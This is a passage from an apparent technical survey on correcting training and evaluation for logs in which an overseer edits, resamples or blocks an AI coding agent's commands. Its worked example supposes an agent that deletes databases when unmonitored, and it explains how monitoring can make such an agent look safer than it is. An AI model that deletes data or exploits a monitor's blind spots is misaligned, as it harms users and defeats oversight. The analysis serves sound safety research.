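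They address this by mixing in some on-policy data. On DMLab-30, a set of tasks in simulated three-dimensional worlds, training only on stored experience performed much worse, but one new sample for every seven stored ones was enough for stable learning. They also discarded stored steps where the policy implied by truncating the weights was too far from the one they were training. For an overseen agent, the new samples would have to come from runs without the overseer.

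### Combining weights with a model of returns

The doubly robust estimator starts from a prediction and uses the weights only to correct its errors. Let Q̂ be an estimate of the return after each action, perhaps from a neural network, and let V̂ be its average under π. Jiang and Li extended the method from single decisions to whole runs by working backwards from the last step:

Vₜ = V̂(sₜ) + wₜ · [rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

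If Q̂ is accurate, the term in brackets is small, so a large weight does little harm. Suppose the developer predicts the rewards for fixing and skipping correctly but expects −4 from a deletion instead of −5. These predictions alone give a value of 0.35. Each logged deletion contributes a correction of 14.5 × (−1). Deletions make up 0.69% of the resampled log, so the average correction is −0.10 and the estimate is again 0.25. The variance per step is about 1.4, compared with 37 for ordinary importance sampling.

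With known weights, the estimator is unbiased even if Q̂ is wrong, provided that Q̂ is fitted on separate data. If the weights are also estimated, the estimator is still correct in large samples when either the weights or Q̂ is right. In the overseen log, Q̂ is likely to be worst for the actions with the largest weights, because the log contains few of them. A developer could improve Q̂ by running deletions in isolated copies.

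Jiang and Li tested the doubly robust estimator on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a weak car must build momentum to climb a hill. The runs had 100 steps, and the logged policy chose among three actions at random. The doubly robust estimator had a smaller error than the ordinary and self-normalised estimators for all four target policies. On a simulated sailing problem, the self-normalised estimator did as well as the doubly robust one for two of the four target policies.

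Even a perfect Q̂ leaves some variance, because the environment is partly random. When nothing is known except the full history of a run, and the reward comes at the end, Jiang and Li prove that no unbiased estimator can have a variance below:

Σ E[ (w₁ · … · wₜ₋₁)² · Var(V(sₜ)) ]

Var(V(sₜ)) measures how much chance events in the environment, given the history so far, change the expected return. The squared weights multiply this variance, so the term can still grow exponentially. If every command gave the same result each time, the term would be zero after the first state. Tests that fail at random, network errors and replies from users make it positive. The bound is therefore most favorable for a coding agent in a closed, repeatable environment with a very good model of returns.

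### Weighting states instead of runs

All of these estimators multiply weights along the run, even when different histories lead to the same situation. Liu and colleagues avoid the product by weighting each state according to how often the two policies visit it. Let d_π(s) be the share of time the agent alone spends in state s, and d_μ(s) the share in the log. The weight for one logged step is:

[d_π(s) / d_μ(s)] · [π(a | s) / μ(a | s)]

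An example with states arranged in a circle shows the gain from using the state ratio instead of the product of step weights along a run. One policy mostly moves clockwise and the other mostly counterclockwise. The product varies enormously, but both policies spend equal time in every state, so the state ratio is 1 and a single step weight remains.

The coding agent can benefit in the same way if all that matters about the past is whether the database still exists. After 19 steps, the database would have been deleted in 86% of runs by the agent alone and in 12% of resampled runs. The state ratio is about 7 if the database is gone and 0.15 if it is intact. For the twentieth step, the mean squared weight is about 14, instead of 25 million.

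Nobody knows the state ratios in advance, so Liu and colleagues estimate them from a balance condition. In a process that has settled down, the correct ratio for any state equals the average of the weights on the logged steps that lead into it. They train one function to satisfy this condition and another to find where the first fails to satisfy it. The method assumes that the log includes every relevant state and that both functions are flexible enough. If they are not, the estimate is biased, and the size of the bias is hard to check.

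*Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) estimates the state distribution separately at each step. For a finite set of states, it proves an error bound that grows only polynomially with the length of the run. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines the state ratios with a value estimate, so the result can be accurate if either one is.

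These methods depend on the Markov property, which means that the current state contains everything from the past that affects the future. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) shows that the best achievable error grows polynomially when this property holds. Without it, the large-sample variance of any well-behaved estimator grows at least exponentially, as long as the two policies keep differing and the outcomes stay uncertain. Any process becomes Markov if the state is defined as the whole history, but Kallus and Uehara show that the state weights then equal the product of the step weights, so the advantage disappears.

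A language-model agent is in that position, since it reads its own history before each action and almost never sees the same history twice. State weights help only if the developer replaces the history with a summary, such as which files have changed, which tests fail and whether the database exists. If the summary leaves out something that affects the agent's later choices, the estimate is biased. For example, an agent that has just read an error message may act differently from one that reached the same files without seeing one, but a summary of the files would treat the two as the same.

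## Off-policy corrections in large language model training

Developers of language models have to correct for off-policy data even without an overseer, because in ordinary reinforcement learning the samples almost never come from exactly the policy being updated. They use corrections that take little compute and keep training stable but introduce some bias. Most of these require only the probability of each logged token under two policies, so a developer could apply them to an overseen log with little new code. But they work by limiting large weights, and correcting an overseen log requires large weights for the actions that the overseer usually blocks.

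### Mismatch without an overseer

Part of the mismatch comes from stale samples. A training system usually generates a large batch of responses with one version of the model, then splits it into smaller batches and updates the model on each, so by the last update the responses come from an outdated policy. Asynchronous systems save time by generating new responses while training continues, so a response may be many updates old when it is used. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that staleness is most severe for tasks such as agentic coding, where some runs finish in minutes and others take hours or days.

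The rest comes from software. Developers generally use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that the two can give the same token significantly different probabilities even with identical model weights. One reason is that computers round the result of each addition, so programs that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different totals. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a small difference can change which sub-networks a token passes through.

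For a logged token yₜ that follows the text sₜ, the ratio between the two policies is:

ρₜ = π(yₜ | sₜ) / μ(yₜ | sₜ)

Here π is the policy as the training program computes it, and μ is the policy that generated the text. In exact on-policy training, every ratio would be one.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether training can fail solely because the program that generates text and the program that trains the model compute different probabilities. The researchers built a text generator, VeXact, whose probabilities match the training program's exactly, and compared it with vLLM, a widely used generator. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. With vLLM, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, began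 to fall after step 280, dropping from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the score kept rising and reached 0.534.

In tests on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the log-probabilities that the programs computed for each token differed only slightly on average, but the largest gap in a batch could reach about 1.0, which is a factor of 2.7 in probability.

The researchers also trained the smaller model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO. GRPO generates several responses to each prompt and uses each response's score relative to the group as its advantage. Like PPO, it needs the probability that each token had under the old policy. Developers can either recompute this probability with the training program or reuse the one the generator reported. Both choices failed on responses of up to 8,192 tokens. The training reward stayed near 0.93 with VeXact, but fell to about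 0.4 with the reported probabilities and almost to zero with the recomputed ones.

The failure with reported values is surprising because they give the correct ratio. The researchers suggest that the updates exploited numerical quirks of the training program, which disappeared when the generator ran the new model. In the first ten steps of one check, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the direction opposite to the advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

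### Limits on the weight of each token

Most systems avoid the product of all the token ratios in a response and weight each token separately. Truncated importance sampling also caps the weights, so the update becomes:

Σ min(ρₜ, c) · A · ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ)

where A is the advantage of the response and c is the cap. Li (2025), in *Rollout Correction*, a guide to the open-source training library verl, gives a default cap of 2 and a typical range of 1.5 to 5. The ratio for one token corrects the choice of that token, but not the probability of reaching the text before it.

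Masking gives a token no weight if its ratio falls outside a range. IcePop, for example, uses the range from 0.5 to 5. GRPO and PPO ignore a token if its advantage is positive and its ratio has risen above 1 + ε, or if its advantage is negative and its ratio has fallen below 1 − ε. This stops the update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved far enough.

Rejection discards a whole response when its total mismatch is too large. The test sums a measure such as −log ρₜ or ρₜ − 1 − log ρₜ over all tokens and compares the sum with a threshold. One preset in verl drops a response if the product of its ratios is below 0.5 or above 2.

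In the controlled experiments that combined token truncation with rejection, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's reward closely followed that of the run without any software mismatch. Rejection worked better when its test measured the gap between the two programs than when it measured how far the policy had moved since the sample. The experiments covered only mathematics, and the researchers warn that thresholds are hard to choose without an exact generator for comparison.

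### Weights for a whole response

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) returns to the product but takes its geometric mean:

(ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρ_T)^(1/T)

GSPO then applies a clipping rule like GRPO's to the entire response. Dividing the log of the response's probability ratio by its length T keeps the weight close to one but removes most of the correction. If every token has a ratio of 1.001, the exact weight is 2.7 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 148 for one of 5,000. GSPO gives both a weight of 1.001.

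Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, use the full product W and limit it with a smooth function. They look for a distribution of responses that stays close to the logged data, favours responses that π makes more likely, and keeps the average W below a limit. The solution leads to the weight:

φ(W) = W^a · exp(b(1 − W))

An on-policy response has W = 1 and a weight of 1. The weight falls toward zero when W is very small or very large. Shen and colleagues set a = 2 and b = 3 for positive advantages, and a = 3 and b = 2 for negative ones. With a negative advantage, the weight is 0.34 at W = 0.5 and 0.04 at W = 5.

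The VESPO experiments used models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and made the data staler by taking more updates from each batch. VESPO's advantage was largest on the 30-billion-parameter model, where it averaged 70.0% on four mathematics tests with eight updates per batch, compared with 59.1% for GSPO and 57.0% for GRPO. With 64 updates, VESPO scored 61.8%, GRPO 48.6% and GSPO 47.6%. On the 8-billion-parameter model, VESPO only tied with the best other method. Dividing by length made VESPO collapse after about 350 steps, apparently because longer responses came to dominate the updates.

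Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, accept that the weights will sometimes be uneven and make the update smaller when they are. In their experiments, the effective sample size fell shortly before training collapsed, as a few responses came to dominate each update. Their method, Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), multiplies the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by:

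√(ESS ratio of this batch / ESS ratio in on-policy training)

The ESS ratio is the effective sample size divided by the number of responses. VCPO also replaces the usual average-reward baseline with one chosen to reduce noise:

b = Σ wᵢ² ‖gᵢ‖² Rᵢ / Σ wᵢ² ‖gᵢ‖²

For each response i, wᵢ is its weight, gᵢ is the gradient of its log-probability, and Rᵢ is its reward. Responses with large weights and large gradients add the most noise, so they count most in the baseline. VCPO caps the weight of a whole response at 8.

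A 7-billion-parameter model trained with VCPO on samples up to ten updates old scored 71.6% on a mathematics test. With fully synchronous training, the model scored 72.0% but took about 45% more computing time to train. Training with the same cap, but without the other two changes, collapsed. VCPO remained stable with samples up to 128 updates old. Huang and colleagues also trained a model that could make up to five tool calls in responses of up to 12,000 tokens. Trained with VCPO on samples two updates old, it scored 27.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 26.7% after synchronous training, and took 40% of the computing time.

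### Newer methods that avoid large ratios

Marek and Ryabinin argue that training collapses because of a bias that has nothing to do with which responses succeed. Let s be the gradient of the log-probability of the next token, and s̄ its average over tokens drawn from μ. The expected update then has two parts:

E[R · s] = E[R] · s̄ + Cov(R, s)

The covariance contains the information about which tokens led to high rewards. The first part, called drift, moves π toward μ whenever the average reward is positive. In on-policy training s̄ is zero, so there is no drift. With mismatched software, μ is a slightly distorted copy of π. Each update moves the model toward the distorted copy, then the generator loads the updated model and distorts it again, so the error accumulates. Fine-tuning on another model's text avoids this loop because the other model stays fixed.

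Their remedy, score centering, subtracts s̄ from s for every token and uses no ratios. It needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens under μ, but storing only the 128 most likely ones worked equally well in their tests. To produce a severe mismatch, they rounded the generator's numbers heavily while a 30-billion-parameter model trained on responses of up to 1,024 tokens. In the hardest setting, training accuracy reached 30% with score centering and 12% with truncated weights, while every other method ended below 5%. Under mild rounding, training was stable even without a correction. In a separate test with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the generator received new weights only every 64 steps, and score centering did best when combined with truncated or masked weights.

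*EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) weights each token by the product of the ratios up to and including that token. This prefix ratio corrects for both the choice of the token and the probability of reaching it. Later ratios are unnecessary if the advantage is exact, because the advantage already averages over what follows. In practice, EPIC takes the geometric mean of the ratios in the prefix, as GSPO does for the whole response, and clips it when the prefix has drifted too far. The limit loosens as the text grows longer.

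EPIC averaged 39.3% on four mathematics tests with a 30-billion-parameter model, eight updates per batch and responses of about 9,000 tokens. GSPO averaged 32.8%, and the best of the other clipping methods averaged 35.5%. Each figure is an average over three runs.

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Selective Importance Sampling (SIS), which applies a random test to each token. The test accepts a token with probability ρₜ/M, where ρₜ is the token's importance ratio and M is the largest ratio among the possible next tokens. Accepted tokens get a weight of one, and rejected tokens keep ρₜ. The accepted tokens do follow π, but changing their weights generally biases the average, because exact importance weighting requires every token to keep its own ratio. The paper concludes instead that the new weights add no bias. The bias is small when all ratios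 are near one, but the token with the largest ratio always passes the test and so loses its extra weight.

With SIS, GRPO's average on four mathematics tests rose from 51.3% to 57.7% for a 30-billion-parameter model. For an 8-billion-parameter model that used a search tool, it rose from 45.9% to 47.8%. SIS also improved accuracy when the 8-billion-parameter model took up to 16 updates from each batch.

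Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, separated the ratio's two roles in GRPO, which are weighting the update and determining which tokens to clip. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle with two updates per batch. Removing the weight had little effect on stability, but training became unstable without clipping.

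Their alternative, Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO), uses no ratio. It drops responses to which the current model already assigns a high probability, with a geometric mean above about 0.86 per token. On mathematics tests, LGPO scored 26.0% and GRPO scored 25.5%. LGPO also cut training time by about 15%. Zhang and colleagues expect it to do worse as the data become more off-policy, although it remained stable with up to 16 updates per batch.

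They also report that GRPO collapses when it takes only one update per batch, because the ratio is then always one and clipping has no effect. But even then, the generator and the training program usually compute slightly different probabilities, so this software mismatch may have contributed. In the VeXact experiments, training with one update per batch and no clipping was stable once the mismatch was gone.

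The gains are hard to compare across these papers. *VESPO*, *EPIC* and *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* all train the same 30-billion-parameter model on versions of the same mathematics dataset, but they report AIME 2024 scores of 40.0%, 23.6% and 25.5% for ordinary GRPO. This 16.4-point range is larger than the average gain that any of the three papers reports for its own method on this model over the best or corresponding baseline.

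### Why an overseer's changes may be invisible

None of these papers reports training on logs in which an overseer changed the model's actions. The experiments with search and other tools used only the models' own actions. Any judgement about logs with overseer changes therefore has to rest on the formulas.

Software mismatch changes nearly every token's probability a little. An overseer leaves most of a run unchanged, but it may replace a whole command or make one kind of command much rarer. It also acts on commands, while the corrections compare token probabilities, so a correction can miss the overseer's influence entirely.

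The problem is clearest with resampling. The agent wrote every command in the log, and the generator recorded each token's probability at the time. If the model has not changed since then, every ratio is one. But the overseer let only 5% of deletions through, so each logged deletion in the coding example should have a weight of 14.5. The recorded probabilities reflect how the agent chose its commands, but not which of them the overseer let through. The effective sample size would therefore look perfect, and there would be no measured drift for score centering to remove.

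The training program can also miss an overseer's edits. If it recomputes the old probabilities, it treats the editor's text as though the agent had written it, and the ratios are again one. According to Li's guide, a common cause of collapse is a similar error, in which developers assume that the training program's old policy generated the text. To correct for an edit, the program needs at least a record of which tokens the editor wrote.

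### Too little weight on the actions that got through

Suppose the developer has solved this problem and computed a correct weight for each command. When the overseer edits commands, a deletion in the log should have a weight of 20, so capping weights at 2 keeps only a tenth of its contribution. The cap does not affect the ordinary tokens around the deletion, because their ratios are near one. Almost all of the bias therefore falls on the action that the overseer was there to stop.

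The policy gradient on the deletion shows how much this matters. With the log's average reward of 0.88 as the baseline, it is:

| Correction | Gradient on deletion |
|---|---|
| None | −0.029 |
| Score centering | −0.029 |
| Weights capped at 2 | −0.049 |
| Score centering and weights capped at 2 | −0.049 |
| Weights outside 0.5 to 5 masked | +0.004 |
| Exact weights | −0.525 |

The cap closes only 4% of the gap between no correction and exact weights. Masking is worse because it removes the deletions and leaves the agent slightly more likely to propose one.

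Score centering solves a different part of the problem, the drift. In the example, s̄ equals μ − π, the update that imitates the log, so the drift is that update multiplied by the average reward. Removing the drift makes the update independent of the baseline, so lowering every reward by 2 would no longer teach the agent to delete the database. But centering cannot make up for the deletions that the overseer kept out of the log.

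Li's guide recommends rejecting samples with large weights when they are "likely garbage rather than signal". This is reasonable for software mismatch, where an extreme ratio may come from a numerical error. In an overseen log, however, the largest weights belong to dangerous commands that got past the overseer, which are the best evidence of what the agent would do without oversight.

### What happens to a passage from another model

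An edited passage has the opposite problem, because its weight is very small. Suppose the editor writes a 50-token command and the log records the editor's probability for each token. The agent would have given 45 of the tokens the same probability, but it gives each of the other five, which might specify a different file or tool, only 0.05 times the editor's probability. The ratio for the whole passage is 0.05⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

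With token-level weights, the five unusual tokens contribute almost nothing to the update, while the other 45 keep their full weight. The agent therefore learns how to complete the editor's command but hardly learns to choose it. The agent's own later steps also keep their full weight, even though it would rarely have reached them without the edit.

A whole-response weight applies equally to every step in the run. If all the other ratios are one, every step gets a weight of 3 × 10⁻⁷, including the agent's own steps before the edit. That is close to the right weight for the complete run when estimating how the agent would behave alone, but it wastes training data, because one late edit effectively removes everything the agent did earlier.

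GSPO averages over length, which gives a misleading result. In a run of 5,000 tokens, it turns the same product into a ratio of 0.997, which is below the usual clipping range that Marek and Ryabinin list, 0.9997 to 1.0004. Clipping then drops the run if its advantage is negative but keeps it at almost full weight if the advantage is positive. The agent would therefore learn from the runs that the editor rescued and not from those in which the edit failed to help.

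The next table compares the methods on runs with a negative advantage. It assumes that all other ratios are one, that each run has 5,000 tokens, and that the deletion or edit comes at about token 2,000. EPIC's limits also depend on how predictable the text was, so for EPIC the table assumes an average token probability of 0.8 under the logging policy.

| Method | Deletion that should have a weight of 20 | Run with a 50-token edit |
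|---|---|---|
| Truncation at 2 | 2 | Five tokens at 0.05, the rest at 1 |
| Masking outside 0.5 to 5 | 0 | Five tokens dropped, the rest at 1 |
| Rejection outside 0.5 to 2 | 0 | Whole run dropped |
| GSPO | 1.0006 | Whole run dropped |
| VESPO | Almost 0 | Almost 0 for the whole run |
| VCPO | 8 | Almost 0 for the whole run |
| EPIC | 0 | Dropped from the first unusual token onward |
| SIS | 1 | Five tokens at about 0.05, the rest at 1 |

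VCPO keeps more of the deletion's weight than any other method in the table, but it also reduces the learning rate. In a batch of 128 responses, one weight of 20 among weights of one lowers the effective sample size to 41 and the learning rate by 43%. Rare evidence of harm in the log would therefore slow learning much more than the loss of edited runs would. If ten edited runs dropped out of a batch and left 118 ordinary ones, the learning rate would fall by only 4%.

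EPIC is the only method here that keeps the agent's steps before the edit and drops those after it. When the advantage is positive, however, EPIC keeps the later steps at nearly full weight, as GSPO does.

LGPO has no weight for either case. It drops responses that are very likely under the current model, so the unusual text in an edit would make a run more likely to stay in the data. The finding that training can work without the ratio comes from small models trained on text sampled from slightly older versions of themselves, so it is weak evidence about a log in which one action is twenty times too rare.

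A correction for the overseer has to reduce the influence of the edits and give more weight to similar proposals that the overseer didn't edit. The existing methods can reduce the influence of the edits, but they limit or cancel the extra weight. For example, rejecting runs by the product of their ratios would leave mostly runs that the overseer never edited, which make the agent look safer than it is.

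### Separate corrections for software and oversight

A developer can avoid much of this by correcting for the software and the overseer separately. After leaving the edited tokens out of the loss, the weight for a token in command a would be:

min(ρₜ, c) · 1/(1 − q(a))

The first factor corrects for staleness and software mismatch, and a low cap on it does little harm. The second corrects for the overseer's changes and applies equally to every token in the command. It can have its own, much higher cap, set by how much noise the developer can accept. One mode of the verl library uses a similar separation, with one ratio for the software mismatch and another for the change in policy since the sample was generated.

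Like any single-step weight, this one corrects the mix of actions in each state but not how often the run reached that state.

Repeated training adds a further risk. Marek and Ryabinin's explanation of collapse suggests that a filter on the agent's own output is more dangerous than a fixed editor, because the filter's distortions build up with each round of training. Damage from software mismatch builds up in the same way and can take hundreds of steps to become visible, so a short test on an overseen log could miss this buildup.

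A direct experiment would train the same agent on one overseen log in three ways: with no correction, with a standard token-level correction, and with separate weights for the overseer. It would have to include tests without the overseer.

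## Actions that were always blocked, and what must be recorded

A separate weight for the overseer exists only if the overseer sometimes lets the action through. In the coding example, 5% of proposed deletions pass, so the log contains some of their results. Many monitors instead give each command a suspicion score and block everything above a fixed threshold. For a given command in a given state, the flag probability q is then either zero or one. If every deletion scores above the threshold, the log contains no deletions, and the weight π/μ has a zero denominator.

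Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, state the condition that fails here. A logging policy has full support for a target policy if:

μ(a | s) > 0 for every action a and state s with π(a | s) > 0

Whether a log has full support depends on the target. A log without deletions has full support for an agent that never deletes anything, but not for the coding agent acting alone.

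### Bias that more data cannot remove

Missing support is easy to confuse with high variance, but more data fixes only high variance. If an agent proposes 100,000 deletions in a million steps and the overseer catches and edits 95% of them, the log contains about 5,000 executed deletions. If the overseer catches 99.9%, the log contains about 100. The estimated effect of deletions is then noisy, but a log ten times as long would contain about ten times as many. If the overseer catches every deletion, even a log of a billion steps will contain no executed deletions.

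The weighted average then converges to the wrong value because it omits the term for deletions, which has the same effect as giving them a reward of zero. If the overseer blocks every deletion and nothing else, the estimate converges to 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75, although the agent alone earns 0.25. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the bias always equals the expected reward from the unsupported actions with its sign reversed. In this example, that expected reward is 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5, so the bias is 0.5.

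A learner that maximises this estimate can fail badly, because zero may be better than any reward in the log. If every reward were lowered by 2, fixing would earn −1 and skipping −1.5, but a policy that always deletes would be estimated at zero, the highest of the three. Even with unlimited data, the learned policy can fall short of the best one by the full range of rewards times the largest probability that any candidate policy gives to unsupported actions. When Sachdeva and colleagues shifted the rewards in one experiment from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0, the accuracy of plain importance weighting dropped sharply.

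The average weight can reveal unsupported actions. It equals one with full support, and otherwise falls below one by the agent's probability of choosing an unsupported action. For example, when the overseer blocks all deletions and the agent draws again, fixes and skips both have a weight of 0.9, so the average is 0.1 below one. The effective sample size does not reveal this gap, because it is at its maximum whenever all the weights are equal.

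*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) treats effective sample size and missing support as separate warning signs. Across 540 test conditions, their correlations with the actual error were modest, at −0.41 and +0.42 respectively. The paper's screen marks a log as fragile if the effective sample size is below 36% of the actual size or if the unsupported probability exceeds 2%, but the paper recommends these thresholds only for ranking risks. The log without deletions would pass the first test and fail the second.

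Both checks require a way to tell whether two actions are the same, and a coding agent seldom writes the same command twice. *OTROPE* (2026), a method for evaluating language models on logged text, uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. It divides the distance from each target text to the nearest logged text by the distance to the nearest other target text. The ratio was 0.98 for GPT-4 on conversations from Chatbot Arena, which indicates good coverage. On the RewardBench 2 dataset, it was 5.7 to 5.9, and the estimates had larger errors. This check could be misleading for commands. The commands to delete a temporary folder and to delete a database may differ by one word, so their embeddings may be close even if the overseer always allows one and always blocks the other.

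Leaving some actions out of a log causes too little bias to matter. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that it can even reduce the total error when a state is rare and the list of actions is long. If the agent would take an action with a reward of −5 once in 10,000 steps, omitting that action biases the estimate by only 0.0005 per step.

### Selective labels

Researchers who study lending, bail and medicine call this the selective-labels problem, in which a decision-maker's choices determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases the defendant. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the version with a fixed threshold, in which a model scores each loan applicant and the lender learns whether an applicant repays only if the score is above the threshold.

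D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls trying to evaluate a model on a small-loans company's records. The records could show how a stricter system would have performed, because every loan it would have refused had a repayment history, but not what would have happened to applicants whom the loan officers had turned down. An overseer's log likewise contains the results of commands that a stricter overseer would block, but not of those that only a more lenient overseer would allow.

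Deferral to a person adds another problem, because the person may act on facts that the log lacks. Suppose a fifth of proposed deletions affect a disposable copy and earn 0, while the rest destroy real data and earn −5. A reviewer who knows which is which approves only the harmless ones. If the log doesn't record whether the database was a copy, deletions appear to pass 20% of the time, so each approved deletion gets a weight of 5. The weights average one, and there seems to be no gap. But the estimated reward for a deletion is 0, when the true average is −4.

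*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact results under two assumptions. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded details, whether the outcome is visible is unrelated to what the outcome would be. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of passing. A threshold monitor that reads only logged text meets the first assumption but not the second. A well-informed reviewer may violate the first while appearing to meet the second.

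Inferring the missing results from the visible ones is therefore risky. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites a 2004 finding by Crook and Banasik that such inference works only under narrow conditions in consumer credit. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail even when the record contains everything the decision-maker knew. It proposes using experts' consistent decisions to fill in missing labels. For a coding agent, this could mean labelling a command as harmful if reviewers always refuse it. That takes little work, but it assumes that the reviewers are right, and the logs can't test this assumption because the refused commands never ran.

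### Bounds on the agent's value

*DOLCE* (2025) describes two options when the log does not cover the policy being evaluated. One is to evaluate a different policy that the log does cover, and the other is to report a range for the original policy's value. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) develops the second option. It splits a policy's value into a part that can be determined from the log and a part that cannot, then finds the lowest and highest possible values of the unknown part.

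In the original coding example, suppose the results of all flagged proposals are unknown and rewards lie between −5 and 1. The proposals that pass contribute:

0.57 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.005 × (−5) = 0.62

Flagged proposals make up 0.275 of all proposals. If they all earned −5, the value of the agent acting alone would be 0.62 − 1.375 = −0.755. If they all earned 1, it would be 0.62 + 0.275 = 0.895. The true value, 0.25, lies between these bounds, but so does 0.88, the average reward in the edited log. The width of the range is the flag rate times the range of rewards, 0.275 × 6 = 1.65, and a longer log would not narrow it.

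Importance weights recovered 0.25 exactly because they rely on an extra assumption, that a flagged deletion would have earned the same as a deletion that passed. The bounds assume nothing about flagged proposals except the limits on reward. Partial knowledge gives results in between:

| What the developer knows about flagged proposals | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.755 | 0.895 |
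| Results unless two monitors would both flag the proposal | −0.17 | 0.83 |
| Results of all flagged fixes and skips | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| They earn the same as unflagged actions of the same kind | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second row is for two monitors that have the same flag probabilities but decide independently. The system randomly chooses which monitor's decision to apply to each proposal and records both decisions. A proposal's result is certain to be hidden only if both monitors flag it, which happens 16.7% of the time. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the same idea with human decision-makers, since one may reveal an outcome that another would have hidden.

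*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a trial in which people make every decision and chance determines whether they see an AI recommendation. The paper derives the tightest possible bounds on how well the AI would classify cases by itself. D'Amour explains that combining the two groups helps less than it might, because nobody can observe how a person would have decided the same case under the other condition, so the overlap between the groups' decisions is unknown. Developers who use models as overseers avoid this difficulty because they can run both overseers on every proposal.

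Khan and colleagues narrow the range further by assuming that similar cases have similar results. Suppose the monitor blocks any command that deletes more than 100 records, that deleting exactly 100 earns 0.2 on average, and that each extra record changes the expected reward by at most 0.01. Deleting 150 records must then earn between −0.3 and 0.7 on average. For 10,000 records, the assumption doesn't narrow the range, which is again −5 to 1.

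A test of the approach used a classification dataset, treating its four classes as actions and removing from the logging policy every action with a probability below 5%. With 10,000 samples and a fairly weak smoothness assumption, the range contained the true value, to within 0.01, in 98.4% of trials. A stronger assumption conflicted with the fitted results in about 89% of trials, and those trials produced no range. The data can therefore show that some assumptions are too strong, but only from outcomes in cases where the overseer let the action through.

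A developer could also assume that the expected reward never rises as the suspicion score rises. The expected reward of blocked commands is then no higher than that of the most suspicious permitted ones, which lowers the top of the range but leaves the bottom unchanged. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses cases close to a decision boundary, where a fixed rule chooses different actions for nearly identical cases. Such cases might help a developer decide whether to raise the threshold slightly, but they give no information about commands with very high scores.

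### When gaps make a cautious learner safer

A developer who wants to train a good agent rather than measure the current one may not need the missing results. Sachdeva and colleagues compared several ways to train on a log with gaps. Forbidding every unsupported action performed poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best action. Giving unsupported actions the worst possible reward usually did better, but not as well as limiting the total probability that the new policy could give them. With that limit, accuracy on an image-classification task fell only from 88.4% to 84.7% as the share of unsupported actions rose from 43% to 81%. For the coding agent, a 1% limit would keep the bias from missing rewards in its estimated value to at most 0.05.

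Some algorithms for offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed log, already avoid gaps in the data. These pessimistic algorithms lower the estimated value of actions that lead outside the data. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that this pessimism can make up for completely wrong rewards. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards with their signs reversed. The resulting policies often did better than the policy that had collected the data, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true rewards. The experiments covered five algorithms and about 16,000 trained agents.

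One of their examples closely resembles a log in which the overseer ends runs. An agent on a grid has to reach a key without touching lava, and any run that touches lava is stopped during data collection. The learning algorithm gives these shortened runs the lowest possible return, so it learned to reach the key when trained with any of the three wrong rewards. Imitation failed on the same data because copying an action from the log can still lead to a state where the data end.

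Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner will do well and rarely leave the states in the data if the data have a positive bias. Data have a positive bias if any policy that stays within them over the long term and does well on the recorded reward also does well on the true task. The theorem also assumes that the data include everything the best policy would do. If an overseer always blocks the only command that can fix a fault, the data don't meet this assumption, and the pessimistic learner will never use that command.

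In the experiments, the effect depended heavily on the positive bias. In the data for a simulated running robot, every run had the same length, so short runs didn't indicate failure, and algorithms trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. The effect was also weaker with data from a mixture of policies, because there were many ways to stay within the data. In a separate safety test, Li and colleagues removed every unsafe step from the data and trained agents with ordinary offline algorithms. The agents performed comparably to those trained with the best specialised methods, but still behaved unsafely on tasks that involved moving in a circle.

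For an overseen agent, the effect depends on how the overseer intervenes and how accurate it is. Ending runs creates the shortened trajectories that a pessimistic learner avoids, whereas editing and resampling let the run continue. All three can keep deletions out of the log, but only if the overseer catches every one. If it misses 5%, the log contains some deletions, and the learner has to rely on their recorded rewards to avoid them. These misses make importance weighting possible, but they also weaken the protection that comes from gaps in the log.

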